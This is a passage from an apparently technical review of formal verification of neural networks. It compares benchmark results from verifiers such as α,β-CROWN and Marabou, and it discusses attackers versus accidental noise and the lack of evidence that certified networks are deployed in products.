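| Camera movement | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
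| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The first four rows fit the pattern, probably because a verifier can split the input box when there are few inputs. In the 2023 competition report, Brix and colleagues mention that PyRAT does this for smaller problems. The taxiing controller extends the idea to an image network, which became verifiable once four numbers described the images, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

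The malware and camera rows are exceptions. Both involve networks with thousands of inputs, yet α,β-CROWN settled 249 of 250 problems. SuperSimple alone found 120 of the 121 malware proofs, so the permitted changes must have been small compared with the networks' margins. The camera changes are typically a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, far less than a moving robot would cause. A large number of inputs therefore doesn't prevent verification if each input can change only a little.

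Having few inputs doesn't make a network easy to verify either. The drone benchmark has the smallest network in the table, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about it within the time limit of about 27 seconds. PyRAT and NNV found some counterexamples but no proofs.

A fairer test would keep the number of parameters fixed and vary the inputs. The closest comparison here is between the networks for aircraft parts, on which α,β-CROWN solved every problem, and the competition's vision transformers, on which it solved 61.5%. The transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and their benchmark leaves out the easy images.

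Baninajjar and colleagues provide another comparison. They ran Marabou, an exact verifier, on a digit classifier with only 100 hidden neurons, a third as many as an ACAS Xu network, but 784 inputs. They checked each of 200 images against nine rival classes, with a limit of 600 seconds:

| Result for 1,800 pairs of image and rival class | Original network | After removing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 41 | 1,237 |
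| Not robust | 805 | 275 |
| Timed out | 954 | 288 |

More than half of the checks on the original network timed out, although it has fewer neurons than the aircraft networks. The tools in the 2026 competition are much faster, so the gap would probably be smaller today. The second column suggests that training matters at least as much as the number of inputs. With the same layers and 784 inputs, removing weights cut the timeouts by 70%, and in 269 cases Marabou proved the new network robust where the original had a known counterexample.

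Image robustness tends to be harder to verify for a network of a given size, mainly because the usual property lets every pixel change by a noticeable amount. None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, since whoever proposed each benchmark also chose its networks, properties and time limits.

### Attackers, noise and safety rules

Only the traffic-sign and malware cases clearly involve an attacker. Someone may want a car to misread a sign, and the author of a malicious program has reason to disguise it. For these uses, a certificate that still holds after an attacker extracts the weights is valuable, and the traffic-sign networks don't have one.

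The collision, taxiing and drone properties are safety rules that would matter even if nobody attacked the system. The properties for aircraft parts concern sensor errors and physical plausibility, and the camera properties concern ordinary movement.

For medical networks, a loose electrode or a moving patient seems a more common problem than an attacker who controls the signal, although Baninajjar and colleagues motivate their work with adversarial examples. A certificate covers both accidental disturbances and attacks only if every change to the signal stays within the certified radius, and movement can disturb a recording by much more than that.

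### Evidence of use in products

None of these studies reports a certified network running in a product. Collins presents its networks as a realistic use case for future avionics systems. Baninajjar and colleagues used a laptop to test theirs on public recordings and don't name a medical device. The competition benchmarks include trained networks and written properties, but Ladner and colleagues don't report that any aircraft, car or robot uses one of the networks.

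Before relying on one of these proofs, a manufacturer would also have to check that it holds for the rounded program on its own chip. The drone proof would need a further check, because the benchmark replaces the laws of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. The stability proof applies to that network, and a real drone may move differently.
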